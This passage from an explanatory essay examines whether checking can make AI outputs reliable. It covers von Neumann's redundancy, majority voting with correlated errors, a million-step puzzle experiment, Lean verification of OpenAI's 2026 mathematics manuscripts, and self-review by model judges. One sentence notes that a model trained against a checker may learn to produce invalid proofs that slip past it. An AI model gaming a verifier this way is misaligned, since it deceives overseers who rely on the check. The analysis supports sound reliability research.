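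Such mistakes can be frequent. György and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lin and colleagues on translating mathematics into a formal language. The translations were correct 76% of the time on problems like those in the training data and 46% on unfamiliar ones. Statistical learning usually does worse on unfamiliar problems, and in the hybrid this weakness affects the translation instead of the reasoning. That may still be progress, since translating a problem can be easier than solving it. Outside mathematics, examples for training a translator may be harder to find.

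A correct translation can also leave out what everyone takes for granted. A person who is told that all buildings have windows will conclude that a particular house has windows, but a symbolic system can't until someone adds that a house is a building. A learned component could supply such facts, but it might also supply false ones.

An organization can avoid much of the translation by restricting the input. An insurer whose customers enter dates and amounts in a form can calculate the payout with ordinary rules and no language model. Customers can still enter the wrong date, and anyone whose accident doesn't fit the form will have to describe it in words.

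## Can checking make an unreliable system reliable?

An insurer that can't eliminate its system's mistakes can still try to catch them before anyone acts on them. It can run the system several times and compare the answers, or use a verifier, a separate procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1940s and 1950s, when computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes and some were always failing.

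### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine can be more reliable than its parts. In these lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, he assumed that every part fails with the same probability ε, independently of all the others. He then imagined three copies of a machine working on the same input, with a "majority organ" that passes on whichever output at least two of them share. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the combined output is wrong with probability

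ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for the possibility that the majority organ itself fails.

If a machine repeats this arrangement at every stage and ε is below one in six, the error rate settles slightly above ε. With parts that fail 8% of the time, it settles at just under 11%. When ε is one in six or more, the error rate drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's rigorous construction, which works for any network, needs parts with ε below 0.73%. It roughly triples the number of parts for every extra step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation with 160 steps in a row would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts, a figure he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

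The machine also cannot be more reliable than the single part that produces its final output. To get around this, von Neumann replaced every line with a bundle of lines. If at least 93% of the lines in a bundle are active, the signal means "yes", and if at most 7% are active, it means "no". With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he estimated that a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines in fewer than two in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of every line to run for eight hours between errors. Gács (1986) also concluded that reliable computing with unreliable parts requires massive parallelism, and added that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

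Von Neumann acknowledged that assuming failures are independent is simpler but less realistic than assuming they can depend on one another. He warned that some networks would preserve and repeat an early mistake, so that errors grow instead of cancelling out.

### What a majority vote can achieve

Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority answer from three attempts is wrong when two or all three are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five attempts, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

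Now suppose that each attempt is still wrong 10% of the time on average, but on 4% of questions every attempt gives the same wrong answer. On the other questions, errors remain independent.

| Number of votes | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if all attempts fail together on 4% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.01% |

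No number of votes will bring the last column below 4%. Voting reduces variance but not bias, and it can even make errors more likely. If a program has only a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of five independent answers has a 32% chance of being correct.

When a language model answers the same question several times, every answer depends on the same training text, parameters and wording, so there is little reason to expect the errors to be independent. Using different models should help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

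### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to stop small errors from ruining a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

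The system calls a language model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a standard strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns its move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. It never has to read the long record of earlier moves, whose length could lower its accuracy.

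The system then votes on each move by asking repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model is wrong about one move in 1,000. Without voting, its chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is about one in 10^456. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a far longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

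Voting works here because the steps are small. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be completely correct, and a vote would almost never include enough correct answers to outvote the wrong ones.

The system also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. With these precautions, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, solved the whole puzzle with no errors.

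However, its mistakes were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. Before the system discarded suspect answers, both were wrong much more often. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for that move, the model made the same mistake of reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and taking the bottom disk for the top one.

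The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A known procedure determines every move, the whole position fits into a short prompt, and each step has one right answer, so the system can count votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure. They accept that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, not devise one. In a smaller experiment, the model itself divided multiplication problems into parts. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is promising, but multiplication also has a known procedure. Nobody has a list of a million small, uniform steps for diagnosing a patient, and carrying out every step correctly doesn't fix a wrong plan.

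### When wrong answers agree

Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered, because a few right answers can then outnumber each wrong one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning changes how scattered wrong answers are. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves their parameters unchanged. Comparing reasoning models with other models would have mixed the effects of reasoning with those of different training. The two Qwen3 models and four others produced 74,944 answers to 1,171 problems, with eight attempts at each problem in each mode.

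For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives six wrong answers and five of them are the same, for example, this chance is 20/30, or 67%. The table shows the averages:

| Test | Smaller model, reasoning off | Smaller model, reasoning on | Larger model, reasoning off | Larger model, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
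| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model used reasoning. This may be because reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The increase appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. The tenth, the larger model on AMC, had only seven such problems, so the jump from 16% to 59% in the table means little.

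Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Althoubi cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is only a rough guide, because the data came from students' own runs, with no record of the exact model version.

The harm to voting was smaller than these results suggest. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their attempts right on 14% of problems, compared with 37% with reasoning off. That left far fewer problems on which the pattern of wrong answers could decide the vote. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that used reasoning and for those that did not. Althoubi does not claim that the concentration of errors made voting measurably less useful overall. Giving more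 weight to confident answers did not help either. None of the 280 combinations of voting method, test and model beat a simple majority after Althoubi corrected for the number of comparisons.

Comparing repeated answers seems to catch some kinds of error better than others. A model that makes up a date may well make up a different one next time. This would explain why abstaining whenever two answers disagreed removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers in the SimpleQA experiment. A model that misreads a puzzle because it resembles a famous one is more likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

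### Why a proof checker differs from a vote

A proof checker tests each proof directly, rather than relying on how many attempts agree. Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians, lets them write definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, it doesn't matter whether a proof came from a professor, a language model or a random symbol generator. Computability limits do not prevent this, because they apply to programs that must answer every question, whereas checking a finished proof only requires going through a finite list of steps.

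Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is valid. A vote among the attempts would be useless, but with a sound checker, which accepts only valid proofs, the model can keep trying until one is accepted. Now suppose the checker also accepts 1% of invalid proofs. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one valid proof and ten invalid ones, so about 91% of the proofs it accepts will be invalid. Small flaws in a checker therefore matter most when correct answers are rare. They matter even more if training has rewarded the model for getting past the checker, since the model may have learned to produce the kinds of invalid proof that the checker misses.

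OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 contained both checked and unchecked mathematics, in 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

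About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, as the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. This is to be expected, since the checker would normally have rejected a complete Lean proof with a sign error. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust it than the withdrawals, which are weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable. All three withdrawals had the same cause, and a single error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a paper without code.

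### From the formal statement to the intended one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but that statement may not be the one people care about. A file might prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The proof would be valid, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions, but the theorem would be worthless. In a long file, a mistake in one definition can make a theorem worthless in the same way without anyone noticing. Lean's conventions may also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. For example, for whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0.

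In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Xena suspects that it published before some of the code was finished. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code checks the main theorem.

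A more recent case is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, that every space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the conjecture and a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, whereas the papers describe infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the checked proof settles it, but the claim that there are infinitely many still depends on the written arguments.

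Code written by AI needs additional checks. A Lean file can declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so the file could assume what it is supposed to prove. A reader can check for this by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. Xena recommends a series of tests for AI-generated code and noted in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, and a result can be no more reliable than the program that approves it, the same limit von Neumann identified for the final part of a machine.

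These gaps are much smaller than the one they replace. To trust a thousand-line proof without a checker, a mathematician has to follow every line. With a checker, the mathematician has to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter. Someone still has to compare them with the paper's claim.

### Fields without a sound verifier

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programming comes closest, since a computer can prove that a program meets a written specification. But the specification may leave something out. If it says only that a sorting program must return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Developers usually rely on tests instead of proofs, and tests cover a limited number of cases. For a legal opinion, a treatment plan or an essay, there may be no written specification.

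Majumdar examined tests on which the best models have nearly equal scores, a sign that progress has stalled. These scores were all close to perfect on mathematics tests with exact checks, but well below the maximum on most writing tests. He attributes the difference to matters of taste that no extra information could settle. Another likely reason is that developers can train a model on huge numbers of mathematical answers that a program has checked, but have no comparable check for essays.

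A common substitute is to have a model judge the output, often the same model that produced it. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and their own output over equally good work by others. When they compare two answers, the order of the answers can change the result.

A judge that favours its own work is a poor safeguard, because it is likely to overlook the flaws that most need correcting. Suppose 20 of 100 reports contain a serious flaw. A reviewer who misses 30% of these flaws lets six bad reports through. If the reviewer is the model that wrote the reports and it misses 80%, it lets 16 through, and the organization may trust them more because they have passed a review. Self-review also shares a weakness with voting, because the model reviews its report with the same gaps in knowledge and the same reading of the instructions that it had when writing it.

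Self-review is more useful when the check differs from the work that produced the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 takes some searching, but checking 101 and 103 takes one multiplication. A model that runs the program it wrote, or looks up a quotation it gave, gains evidence it didn't have when it wrote the answer. It gains much less from rereading the answer and asking whether it seems right.

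### The cost of checking

Checks also reject correct answers. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a check rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 10% to 1.2%, but the check rejects 90 right answers along with 90 wrong ones, so 18% of the answers become abstentions, half of them unnecessary. Sending the rejected answers to a person can recover many of them, but this takes that person's time. In an emergency, the delay may do more harm than a small risk of error.

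Proof checkers are an extreme case. A sound checker accepts no invalid proofs, but it also rejects every valid argument that nobody has written out in full detail. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code, and most of them may well be correct. Accepting only manuscripts with checked proofs would have excluded the three withdrawn papers, along with hundreds of others.

The cost of writing out such proofs is falling quickly. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released before the October manuscripts, a model found all ten solutions using tokens that would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total, then wrote a Lean proof for each. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Voting has also become cheap enough for some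 purposes. The million-step experiment needed at least three model calls per move, or more than three million in total, which was practical only because a small model was good enough.

A check that takes little effort can still be a bad one if people apply it carelessly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into checkable form, but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly will at best waste resources and will more likely do lasting damage.
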